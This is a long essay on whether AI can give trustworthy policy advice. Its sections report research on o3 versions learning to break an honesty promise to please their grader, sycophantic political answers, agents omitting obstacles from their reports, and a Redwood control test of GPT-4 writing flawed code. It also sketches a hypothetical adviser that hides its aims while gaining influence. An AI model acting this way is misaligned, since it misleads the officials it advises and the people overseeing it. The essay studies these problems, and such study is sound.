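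The two leaders performed differently on the test even though they roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. If judgement simply followed from skill on checkable tasks, they should have done about equally well. Something else in how Anthropic and OpenAI build their models must matter, and companies could presumably do more of it. The test may also exaggerate how far away good judgement is. Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that task.

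### Learning to please the grader

A model that tries to do what its developers intend and one that tries to do whatever its grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right thing. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what models believed about their graders. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that aimed to make it more capable and included no safety training.

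The researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and company leaders who prefer honesty; the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest with its supervisor. The table gives the share of attempts in which each copy broke the promise.

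| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend across 14 coding tests that used arbitrary style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, though its strength varied between tests. When the documents described a conflict between users and company leaders and didn't mention the grader, behaviour changed comparatively little during training. So the later versions had become more sensitive to the grader in particular, rather than to any authority the documents mentioned.

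The experiment covers only one training run of an old model on coding tasks, without the safety training a released model would have had. But Højmark and colleagues give a reason to expect the same tendency elsewhere: working out what the grader wants helps on almost every kind of task. A talent for pleasing graders might therefore carry over from programming to policy more easily than good judgement does. Pleasing the grader often does little harm in programming, because good tests reward programs that work. But if an official graded policy advice by how welcome it was, a model with this talent would tell the official what they wanted to hear.

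A model that has learned to please may still be able to produce the right answer. In the promise experiment, the late version's written reasoning often made its choice explicit. Developers might be able to get good advice by changing the model's goal, without teaching it anything about policy. How well this works depends on whether training in good behaviour carries over to situations the training didn't cover.

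*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026) found that training on checkable tasks sometimes improves judgement. After older Claude models were trained to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, their own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to almost nothing. Training them on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test raised test scores but made no difference in separate audits. This suggests that developers who want honest advice about untried policies should teach a model why honest uncertainty matters, as well as showing it examples of honest memos.

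Anthropic's later experience was less encouraging. In the company's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both findings are about how models behave, so they are indirect evidence about whether a model would give correct advice about a tax. But they suggest that a model that answers honestly in training may not do so when a minister asks about something new.

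### Rules of reasoning and models from the past

Shulman proposes testing rules of good reasoning on questions with known answers before relying on them where no scores are available. Developers already have a method for training models to follow rules written in plain language. Anthropic trains Claude partly by having an AI model judge which of two answers better fits a written principle, such as not lying. Shulman would use the same method for principles of good reasoning.

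Shulman's plan also tests the rules against an AI system trained to deceive. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he mentions an early experiment of this kind by the safety organisation Redwood Research. GPT-4 wrote programs with hidden flaws, and the researchers tested procedures for getting useful code from it without letting the flaws through. They made some progress but did not catch every flaw.

Shulman also wants to test the rules on the hardest questions whose answers are now known. For example, he asks whether an AI system with only the information available in 1900 could have predicted quantum mechanics. Demis Hassabis has proposed a similar test, in which a model that knows only what people knew in 1911 tries to derive general relativity.

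Some models are now trained only on text written before a chosen date. Daniel Göttlich and colleagues at the University of Zurich have built a family of them called Ranke-4B, with cutoff dates such as 1913 and 1929. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, Songrun He, Linying Lv and colleagues (2025) trained a series of models with cutoffs in successive recent years and used them to predict share prices from financial news. These models did about as well as a much larger model whose training text may have covered later events, which suggests that hindsight had not helped the larger model much.

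These models are far less capable than the leading ones, and for early dates that is hard to change because there is little old text to train on. If a small model trained on text up to 1913 fails to predict the Great Depression, the rules may be bad or the model may be too weak to use them. It also lacks most of modern economics and statistics, so it can't show how well an adviser would reason with them.

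History also provides few independent tests. Suppose researchers choose ten major surprises of the twentieth century, turn each into a yes-or-no question, and try 20 different sets of rules. If every set is useless and the model answers at random, each has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight right. But if their results are independent, there is about a 68% chance that at least one of the 20 will do so. Researchers who picked the best set would probably be choosing a lucky one. This supports Shulman's preference for a few simple rules, which are less likely to fit the answers by accident.

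### An experiment that could settle the dispute

A more direct test would use saved versions of a model, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3. A company could continue training a model only on mathematics and code, with no human ratings or written criteria, and save a copy at regular intervals. Each copy would predict the results of policy trials published after its training data ended, as in Vivalt's study. It would also write advice on open-ended questions for experts to grade without knowing which copy wrote it. Comparing these copies with a second model, given the same amount of extra training on ordinary text, would show how much of any improvement came from the checkable tasks.

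| Predictions of trial results | Experts' grades for advice | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Improve | Improve | Skill carries over to policy |
| Don't improve | Don't improve | Skill stays with mathematics and code |
| Don't improve | Improve | The model writes more persuasively without knowing more |
| Improve | Don't improve | The model knows more but can't yet turn it into advice |

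If predictions and grades both rose steadily with programming skill, people who expect transformation first would lose their most important premise. If neither rose, people who expect good advice in time would have to rely on companies or governments paying for separate work on judgement. A small improvement would not settle which comes first. In the earlier illustration, where advice had to reach 8 points before other skills reached 10, advice came first only if more than 80% of each gain in other skills carried over to it.

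AI companies could run much of this test now. They keep old versions of their models, and many trials have reported results since those models' training data ended.

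## Policy questions on which people's values differ

Suppose training does give AI good judgement, and a model can correctly predict every effect of a congestion charge. A mayor who asks it whether to introduce the charge still has to decide how to weigh gains to some people against losses to others. Measurement can't settle that decision, which is one reason Rittel and Webber called such policy problems "wicked".

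In an invented city, everyone accepts this forecast of what a charge would do each year if the city spent the revenue on buses.

| Group | People | Effect on each | Total | Total if the poorest group's losses count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-paid drivers, who save time | 30,000 | +$200 | +$6 million | +$6 million |
| Bus passengers | 100,000 | +$60 | +$6 million | +$6 million |
| Low-paid workers who have to drive | 20,000 | −$400 | −$8 million | −$16 million |
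| Whole city | 150,000 | | +$4 million | −$4 million |

The mayor should adopt the charge if every dollar counts equally, but reject it if the low-paid drivers' losses count double. The recommendation changes at a weight of 1.5, where the drivers' weighted losses equal the other groups' $12 million gain.

People have good reasons to disagree about how much weight to give benefits to poorer people. A dollar usually matters more to a poorer person, and if its value is inversely proportional to income, it counts double for someone who earns half as much. Researchers can study how much money improves poor people's lives, but they can't discover whether a city should aim for the largest total benefit or protect its poorest residents even when everyone else loses more than those residents gain.

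So the mayor's yes-or-no question has no reliable answer, but an adviser can reliably say that the charge is worth adopting for anyone who gives the poorest group's losses a weight below 1.5. The adviser can also look for a plan that more people would support. Suppose the city moves $5 million of the revenue from buses to discounts for low-paid drivers. The drivers' loss falls to $3 million and the bus passengers' gain falls to $1 million. If nobody changes how they travel, the total is still +$4 million with equal weights, and it becomes +$1 million with double weight on the poorest group's losses.

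### False facts in moral arguments

Real disputes are rarely as simple as the table, because people who disagree about values usually disagree about facts too. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Carl Shulman points out that many factual claims in past moral disputes were plainly false. Some people argued against letting women into a profession by claiming that women didn't want to join it, but if that were true, there would have been no need to keep them out. The divine right of kings depended on the claim that God had given monarchs their authority. Shulman expects AI that reasons well to expose many more false claims like these, and thinks every current ideology will lose some of its beliefs.

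Correcting a fact can end a dispute about values without changing anybody's values. If only 5,000 low-paid workers had to drive into the invented city, they would lose $2 million in total. To oppose the charge, someone would then have to give those losses more than six times their normal weight, and few people would do that.

But the people in the original example disagree about the charge even though they already agree on every number. Others may object to any charge because they think public roads should be free, whatever happens to traffic, so more accurate forecasts would not change their minds.

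Some people may also use AI to avoid being corrected. Shulman thinks few would buy a service that openly lied to them, but many might ask an assistant to help them stay true to their faith or their politics. The assistant could then steer them away from contrary evidence, and they might stop noticing. Shulman's best guess is still that AI will bring people much closer together on the facts. Rob Wiblin adds that most people he knows would hate to close themselves off in this way. But a government could impose such assistants on its citizens even if they disliked them.

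### What an adviser could do

The most modest adviser would only show the mayor the table. Elected politicians would still make the decision, and voters could see which trade-off the politicians had made. However, a real table might have forty rows, and a mayor who asked for help would get little. The adviser would also make some value judgements in choosing the rows. For example, leaving out people who live just outside the city would give their losses no weight.

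An adviser could instead answer conditionally, telling the mayor which choice fits which values. Astral Codex Ten suggests this for voters. An AI system would forecast what the country might look like under each candidate, then discuss with the user which future is better by the user's own values, without naming a candidate itself. People can eventually check the forecasts. This approach works less well for people who have never thought about their values in these terms. Hardly any mayor knows whether their weight is above or below 1.5, and how the adviser asks could influence the answer.

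The mayor's own values may not be the right ones to use, since the charge affects 150,000 people. An adviser could instead work out what the population would accept, which is arguably the most democratic approach. But the result depends on how the adviser combines people's views. If everyone in the example votes for their own interests, the charge wins by 130,000 to 20,000. If the adviser considers only the group that does worst, the charge loses. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes an early Google DeepMind system that could use either kind of rule, giving everyone's preferences equal weight at one extreme and considering only the person who disagreed most at the other.

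The boldest adviser would argue for its own moral view. In a society that barred women from the professions, an adviser that reported what most people would accept might have recommended keeping the ban. One that argued well against the ban would have been more useful. But nobody has a test for whether a moral argument is correct, as Wei Dai's work on philosophy makes clear. A few companies' models may also advise thousands of governments, and if those models were wrong about a moral question, they could give all of those governments the same bad advice at once.

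### How models behave when politics comes up

AI companies mostly try to keep their models neutral. According to Astral Codex Ten, a model asked for its opinion will at best say it has none, and at worst work out the user's opinion from earlier chats and repeat it. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) notes that ChatGPT denies having political views, although several studies have found its answers lean left. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) found the same lean in every model it covered, and suggests the models' training text is the likely cause.

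The political lean of models' answers depends heavily on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 500 survey questions that divide American Democrats from Republicans, changing only a short preface in which the person asking stated their politics.

| Who the person asking claimed to be | Share of questions on which the models' answers were closer to Democrats' |
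|---|---|
| No claim | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Törnberg and Schimmel think AI models treat an unidentified questioner as someone on the left. When they asked models to describe this person, 94% of the answers mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. The models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time when asked which answer the person wanted to hear. Standard tests of political slant may therefore partly measure sycophancy towards the tester.

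That probably isn't the whole explanation. On a smaller set of questions, the models' answers moved only slightly to the right when the questioner claimed to be a retiree or an ordinary American, so the models don't seem to lean left only when answering academics. The preface "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" could also be read as a request for a conservative answer, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this almost certainly explains some of the shift.

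In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to comment on short news items about policy, a task closer to policy advice than survey questions with fixed answers. Some prompts described the user's political group, some included the user's opinion, and some did both. The description alone moved all 13 models towards the views that group usually holds. Most models also moved towards a stated opinion, but those most affected by the user's group tended to be the least affected by the user's opinion. A company that tested its model only with stated opinions could therefore miss a shift towards the views of the user's group.

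A conditional adviser should change its recommendations to suit the user's values without changing the facts, but some of the models changed both. When users gave an opinion, the share of answers that left out one side's facts or arguments rose from 9% to 28%, and the share that treated one position as the only defensible one rose from 18% to 38%. Models that knew only the user's group did these things less often, though still more than when they knew nothing about the user. They were also guessing at values they could have asked about. Two models moved sharply to the right for a user described as a committed conservative, even though the user had just expressed a left-wing opinion.

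Fu and colleagues told the models they were writing for a user with a particular background, which may have led them to tailor their answers. AI judges scored the answers, and their scores agreed only moderately with those of people who rated a sample of 100. The models tested were mostly small or from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

An instruction to be neutral may not be enough to fix this. Fu and colleagues gave five models political personas, one of them centrist. The personas changed the models' starting positions but had almost no effect on how far a user could move them. Four of the five models refused to comment less than 0.5% of the time, and the fifth refused at most 4.9% of the time. Models that deny having opinions in an ordinary chat will apparently give them if the prompt asks for commentary.

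### The stated motives of Romanian bills

An adviser that reports what a community would accept has to know what the community's people and politicians care about. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, tested a related ability by giving six models the contents of 15 Romanian bills and asking for the most likely official justification of each. An AI judge compared the answers with the real explanatory memoranda. The three best models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, scored just over 4.6 out of 5, and three open models from Meta scored between 3.75 and 4.

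The models did best on bills that put European Union directives into Romanian law, which follow a standard pattern. They did worst on bills with local motives, such as one that set aside money for a single religious institution, and gave plausible general reasons for these bills instead of the real ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 was good at finding the right kinds of argument but sometimes supported them with invented article numbers and wrong dates, which a busy legislator could easily miss.

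Lucau and Voicu conclude that ignorance of local circumstances is a bigger risk to legislators than a fixed political slant. Their results show that the ignorance is real, but they didn't measure slant, so they can't compare the two risks. The high scores are also less impressive than they look, because the judge never gave less than 3 and tended to prefer longer answers, and because a memorandum contains the reasons politicians chose to publish, which may not be the reasons they had.

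### AI that drafts common ground

An AI system can ask people what they would accept instead of guessing. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine was an early test of this. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings like votes in an election. The members then rank the leading statements themselves and criticise the winner, and the system writes new versions for a final vote.

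*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested the system with 5,734 people. Participants found its statements clearer, more informative and less biased than those of human mediators. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* reports that participants preferred the AI statement in 56% of cases. The lead is small, but the AI took seconds where the human mediators took several minutes. Groups were also less divided afterwards, which did not happen when people discussed the question without a mediator. The results held up in a sample chosen to represent the British population.

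But people can agree on a statement that is wrong. The designers deliberately left factual accuracy aside, so a group that shared a false belief about traffic could endorse a statement based on it. Tessler and colleagues also warn that the system might produce bland statements in much larger groups, and that people might misstate their views to influence the result. In the invented city, nearly everyone could agree that "traffic should fall without hurting low-paid workers", but the mayor would still not know whether to introduce the charge.

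A later system, *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), shows this problem in practice. Each user has an AI delegate that interviews them, then writes opinions and ranks statements on their behalf. The researchers compared ten ways of producing a group statement. The system's own method produced the most representative statements, but AI judges gave them only about 2 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on. Asking a single model to be specific produced the most practical statements, but they were less representative. One judge rated them much less representative and the other only slightly less, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain.

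The delegates may also have replaced some users' views with the model's own. Opinions that delegates wrote without first interviewing the user on the topic were more alike than those written after an interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 began with the same four words. Users could correct their delegates, but only 8 of 91 revised an opinion.

Other researchers have tried to change how people think about an issue before looking for agreement. *Beyond argumentation* describes two experiments with 5,000 people in which an AI system asked users to spell out the arguments for their position. This made extreme views on one kind of gun regulation more moderate. But moderate views aren't always better, since opening every profession to women was once an extreme idea. Some critics think agreement is the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that Habermas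 himself never thought discussion should aim for consensus.

### What values mean for the second milestone

A sensible standard for reliable policy advice is that the adviser gets the facts right, gives everyone the same facts, and says which values would favour which choice. An adviser can do this without knowing the correct moral weights. If the standard also required those weights, it might never be met. For most policy questions, then, differences in values affect how the second milestone should be defined but don't have to delay it.

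Differences in values also matter less often than political arguments suggest. If a policy becomes a bad idea only when one group's losses count ten times as much as other people's, it will suit almost anyone's values. The adviser shows the mayor whether there is a real moral choice to make by calculating the weight at which the recommendation changes. In the invented city that weight is 1.5, and the choice is real because many reasonable people would choose a higher weight and many others a lower one.

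Sycophancy could still cause a delay, because a model that leaves out facts when it learns the user's politics fails even the more sensible standard. Developers can test for this now by asking a model about the same charge twice, once as a conservative and once as a progressive, and checking that both answers include the $8 million loss and the weight of 1.5.

Conditional advice is least useful when a government needs help with the values themselves. If ministers ask whether to give AI systems legal rights, an adviser can say that the answer depends on whether those systems can suffer and how much their suffering should count, but the ministers probably knew that already. Wei Dai's doubts about AI and philosophy still apply to questions like this, and questions about values could delay reliable advice.

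## Whether governments can know which AI advice to trust

Even if an AI system knows what a retraining scheme would do, a finance ministry gains nothing unless its officials have good reason to believe the answer. Suppose following good advice on retraining would gain the country $100 million, following bad advice would lose it $300 million, and ignoring the advice would change nothing. If 70% of the AI advice that reaches the ministry is good and officials can't tell which, following it has an average result of

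0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −$20 million.

The ministry should ignore all of it, including the good advice. If outside tests identify an adviser whose recommendations are good 90% of the time, following that adviser gains an average of $60 million. The ministry now has warranted trust, meaning trust based on evidence that the adviser is reliable.

Carl Shulman gives the example of an official who asks ChatGPT how to regulate its maker, OpenAI. If ChatGPT recommends rules that suit OpenAI, the official cannot tell from the answer alone whether those rules are the best ones, OpenAI trained the model to favour the company, or the model picked up a slant that nobody intended.

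### Evidence that an adviser is reliable

The most obvious evidence that an AI's advice can be trusted is a good record, but only a long record can show that serious mistakes are rare. An adviser who makes a serious mistake 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of making none in 300 recommendations, so a ministry would need roughly 300 recommendations in a row without a serious mistake to be fairly sure that the true rate is below 1%. The results of policies take years to appear, and AI companies release new models every few months, so the record will often belong to an older model. A good record on one subject may also not carry over to another, since ChatGPT could give sound advice about congestion charges and still be biased about OpenAI, the company that makes it.

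Outside auditors can test for that bias. For example, they could ask ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI, ask again with another company's name and the same facts, and compare the answers. Forethought wants auditors to examine a tool's internal workings as well as its behaviour, so that people who disagree about which tools to trust have a record to consult. Audits can fail if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual, or if the auditors depend on the company for money or access. Companies can also limit what auditors publish, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment of its research.

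The public also has to trust the auditors. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman recommends that rival political factions jointly audit AI systems that might one day run police forces and armies, and points out that American election supervisors have to include both parties. Rival factions could audit AI advisers in a similar way, since the opposition is unlikely to accept an adviser that only the government has checked.

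Officials can also compare models built by rivals. Shulman suggests that a conservative who distrusts COVID-19 vaccines might believe an honest model built by other conservatives, which would give the same facts as everyone else's. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a small comparison of this kind when he asked systems from two forecasting companies whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. FutureSearch's system put the chance at 7% and Preseen's at 8.8%, while a human superforecaster said 5 to 10%.

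However, forecasting companies usually build their systems on the same few models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, so the systems may make the same mistakes. Suppose three models each get 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong. The table compares a case where their mistakes are fully independent with one where something misleads all three models on 10% of questions and their other mistakes are independent.

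| Type of mistake | Chance that all three are wrong | Chance that a unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.8% | 98% |
| Half shared | 10% | 86% |

When models share half their mistakes, a unanimous answer is only slightly more reliable than a single model's. AI companies also share some interests. A competitor has no obvious reason to make its model protect OpenAI, but a tax on computing power would hurt the whole industry, so it would prove little if every company's model advised against such a tax.

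Officials don't have to trust an AI adviser as much if it shows its reasoning and sources, because they can check the work themselves. FutureSearch's system cited 212 sources for its forecast about colds. Checking them all would take one person about 35 hours, at ten minutes per source. Checking a random 20 would take just over three hours, and if 5% of the sources were false, the person would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of them. Even if every source is real, the conclusion could still be wrong.

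People who don't check an answer's evidence may trust the answer more just because it cites a lot of it. The Spokesman-Review describes experiments in which chatbots tried to change voters' minds. The researchers thought the chatbots were persuasive because they cited so much evidence, though not all of it was accurate. In one trial, chatbots told not to use facts and evidence were about half as persuasive.

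### Whether models admit what they don't know

Officials would have less to check if an AI adviser reliably told them when it was unsure. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, measures part of this ability with factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, counted only over the questions it doesn't answer correctly. The October figures below come from the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, and the November figure from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

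| Model | Month of report, 2026 | How often it guessed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |

Suppose two models each know the answers to 600 out of 1,000 questions. If the first guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, it gives 236 wrong answers, which is 28% of all the answers it gives. If the second guesses wrongly on 4%, it gives 16, which is less than 3% of its answers. A model could avoid wrong answers entirely by declining every question, so Artificial Analysis publishes an index that rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals.

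OpenAI's models became much better at this and then slightly worse within a few months, so a government can't assume that an update will make its AI adviser better at flagging gaps in its knowledge. The test also covers only facts, and a model may be better at flagging a missing date than a shaky estimate of a tax's effect. Eva Vivalt's study of policy trials is more relevant to advisers, and its results are more encouraging because most of the models gave margins of error of about the right width.

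An AI agent can also mislead people by leaving out what went wrong. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that its new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made these omissions much less common. Without such instructions, an agent might give a ministry a confident report on retraining and not mention that it couldn't open the employment records.

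Chatbots make mistakes even on subjects with clear official answers. Before the November 2026 American midterm elections, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots on the practical details of voting. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that 14% of the answers in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, but the non-profit said it got similar results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers.

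Other tests found higher error rates, partly because they counted more kinds of mistake. In ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), 29% of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and 12% could have seriously misled voters. Two answers gave the wrong date for the election. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study of four chatbots, in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

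A model that is trustworthy on one task may not be on another. Claude beat OpenAI's best model in Epoch AI's test of office work but did much worse than ChatGPT on voting. Avoiding AI isn't necessarily safer. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), produced with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that chatbots mostly rejected foreign governments' false stories and did better than ordinary search engines.

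### AI in official documents

Governments already use AI to write laws and reports, sometimes without knowing it. In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance about stolen water meters before learning that ChatGPT had written it, the Associated Press reported.

The consulting firm Deloitte caused a larger scandal in Australia in 2025. The government had paid it about $290,000 to review the system that penalises welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) describes how Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found the mistakes in the 237-page report. The report credited a law professor at the same university with a book that didn't exist. Rudge had never heard of the book, and its subject was outside the professor's field. The report also cited other nonexistent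 research and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

Deloitte published a corrected version of the report that disclosed its use of an OpenAI model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. It said the corrections didn't affect its findings or recommendations. In its apology letter to the government, Deloitte (2025) admitted "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The report needed further corrections in February 2026, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page.

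Deloitte's findings may be sound, but readers need real references to check them. The report was also an outside audit, which is one of the methods governments might use to find out whether they can trust an AI adviser. Paoli notes that a month before the report appeared, Britain's accounting regulator had warned that the four biggest accounting firms, including Deloitte, were failing to monitor how AI affected the quality of their audits.

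HealthDay's *Community health grants spared for now* (2026) reports that a US judge blocked new rules for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy, after finding that health officials had supported the rules with studies that appear not to exist. The groups that sued said they couldn't find five of the seven cited articles as the department had cited them, and that two seemed completely made up. The judge called such citations a hallmark of AI, but the ruling is preliminary and doesn't establish that anyone used it. The judge also had other reasons for blocking the rules, such as terms the department had never defined.

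*Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five cases in which AI-generated text or citations ended up in official or semi-official documents. Such scandals are poor evidence of how often AI misleads governments, partly because good AI work rarely makes the news. An invented book is also easy to expose by searching for it, but a wrong estimate of a policy's effect that cites real studies may never attract attention.

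### The CRAFT principles

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) proposes a standard for policymakers who use AI. CRAFT stands for control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. The last column shows how a ministry might apply each principle to a report on retraining.

| Principle | What it requires | Example |
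|---|---|---|
| Control | People choose how to use the model and can still do the work without it | The ministry keeps economists who could write the report themselves |
| Rigour | People treat the model's output as unverified until they have checked it | Someone reads every study the report cites |
| Accountability | A named person answers for each decision the model contributes to | One official signs the recommendation |
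| Fairness | People look for groups and views that the model has left out or misrepresented | The ministry consults workers whom published studies rarely cover |
| Transparency | People disclose how they used the model, in more detail if it contributed to the substance | The report states whether AI chose the studies or only corrected the grammar |

Rigour alone would have caught Deloitte's invented references. Fourie and colleagues also disclose that they used a language model to help collect and combine sources, to criticise parts of the document and to draft their summary table. They checked the facts and took responsibility for the result.

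The principles work less well when the adviser knows more than the people checking it. A ministry's economists can confirm that a study exists and supports a claim, but they may not be able to confirm a judgement that none of them could have made. If the ministry acts only on advice its own experts can verify, it gives up much of the benefit of a better adviser. It would lose the most on new problems, such as how to control AI systems that no human expert fully understands.

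### Trusting too much

Governments may also adopt a poor AI adviser and find it hard to replace, which Forethought calls "trust lock-in". People adopt tools they trust, and they trust tools that many others use, so an early tool can stay popular after better ones appear. Its maker may have built it to promote an agenda, but Forethought thinks it more likely that the tool is mediocre and that commercial incentives lead it to praise itself and criticise its rivals. A ministry that asked such a tool whether to replace it would have the same problem as the official who asks ChatGPT about OpenAI.

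Relying on a tool can also weaken people's reasoning, which would make the tool's mistakes harder to notice. Waiting for better tools may not help, because some tool will be first anyway. Forethought points out that if people who worry about lock-in hold back, they leave the first-mover advantage to others.

Some AI safety researchers worry about an AI adviser with goals of its own. Such an adviser might give excellent advice for years because being useful is the best way to gain influence. Officials would start to rely on it to summarise documents and conversations, which would let it control what they saw. It could then influence a few important decisions, such as whether to dismiss a human adviser who had begun to distrust it.

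A good track record offers little protection against an AI adviser that is waiting for a chance to mislead the government. If that adviser and an honest one would both give good advice for five years, their record over that time can't show which one a government has. Auditors would need other evidence, such as an examination of the model's internal workings.

Democracies have survived human advisers with hidden aims, but each adviser can influence only a few officials, who still do most of the important thinking themselves. An AI model with hidden aims could advise thousands of officials at once and do much of their thinking for them.

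### Trusting too little

People may also reject good advice because they don't like it. In July 2026 Scott Alexander used systems from FutureSearch and Preseen to estimate how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on what data centres were doing. The estimates were 1% and 2.2% respectively. Alexander's movement had recently put its money and energy into winning such a treaty, so its members had a reason to dislike these estimates.

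In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander admits to setting both forecasts aside. Alexander argues that this question was probably too unusual for AI forecasters, despite their strong record on elections and wars, and that AI experts have sometimes predicted the future of AI better than superforecasters. Alexander also concedes that setting the forecasts aside looks bad in an essay about other people refusing to trust AI.

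These doubts are reasonable, since no tournament has tested AI on many questions like this one. But they would apply equally to a forecast of 60%, which Alexander would probably have been less eager to dismiss. Alexander could also have accepted the forecasts and still supported the campaign. If the treaty were worth 1,000 times the campaign's cost, raising the treaty's chances by 0.2 percentage points would be worth twice that cost.

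Alexander doubts that AI forecasts will change much in politics, because even people who work with AI every day repeat claims that a chatbot could correct in a moment. Alexander also suggests, more hopefully, that a series of good forecasts could gradually persuade people to rely on AI's judgement. But this might take many years, and AI could transform the economy sooner.

If people come to trust AI forecasts, the forecasts may start to affect the events they predict. Forethought thinks this will become a serious problem only when people trust AI forecasters a great deal. For example, if every campaigner and diplomat had believed the 1% forecast and given up, there would have been no treaty, and the forecast would have counted as a success.

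## What to do while the order is unknown

A government that doesn't know whether reliable AI advice will come in time can work on its hardest policy questions now or leave them to better AI later. It can also try to change the order by helping good advice arrive sooner or by slowing the AI development that would transform the economy.

### The case for waiting

Some work that people do today will soon be worth very little. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of drug discovery. If AI will soon find promising drugs much faster, searching for them by hand now makes a difference only until that AI arrives. The same could be true of policy research. If economists need three years to design a good tax on computing power, and an AI system available in year four can design a better one in a week, the economists' work is useful for about a year.

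Later work would also be better informed. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, made this argument about regulation when he spoke to Wiblin in September 2025. He favors waiting even though he sees an 80 to 90% chance of superintelligence within 20 years, because he worries that companies and agencies adapt to a rule once it exists, which makes a bad rule hard to remove. For example, strict rules on models that anyone can download might leave a few enormous companies in control of AI, which is one of the outcomes he fears most. He admits that downloadable models might instead turn out to be terrible, and thinks nobody knows enough yet to say.

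Ball also expects rules based on a computing power threshold to become outdated. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a threshold set just low enough to cover every dangerous model today would be nine times too high in two years. Ball would rather regulate companies that spend heavily on research, whatever kind of models they build.

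He makes exceptions for well-understood threats, such as quantum computers that could break today's encryption, and for measures that would help in almost any future, such as transparency requirements and whistleblower protections. The wait for more information can be as short as a year. He opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024 but supported its successor, SB 53, a year later, after new reasoning models impressed him.

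Ball has since joined OpenAI, which has an interest in how governments regulate AI. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he expects companies to make a growing share of the most important decisions before they release a model to the public. This weakens his case for a government that reacts to problems as they appear, because neither voters nor officials can react to a model they don't know about.

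*The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* also argues that detailed rules for superintelligence written now would mostly miss their target. It recommends protecting governments' ability to make good decisions later. If AI suddenly replaces a large share of office workers, angry voters may demand drastic measures, and a parliament under that pressure is unlikely to write careful rules for anything. Early work on job losses would therefore help governments handle later questions that nobody can yet describe.

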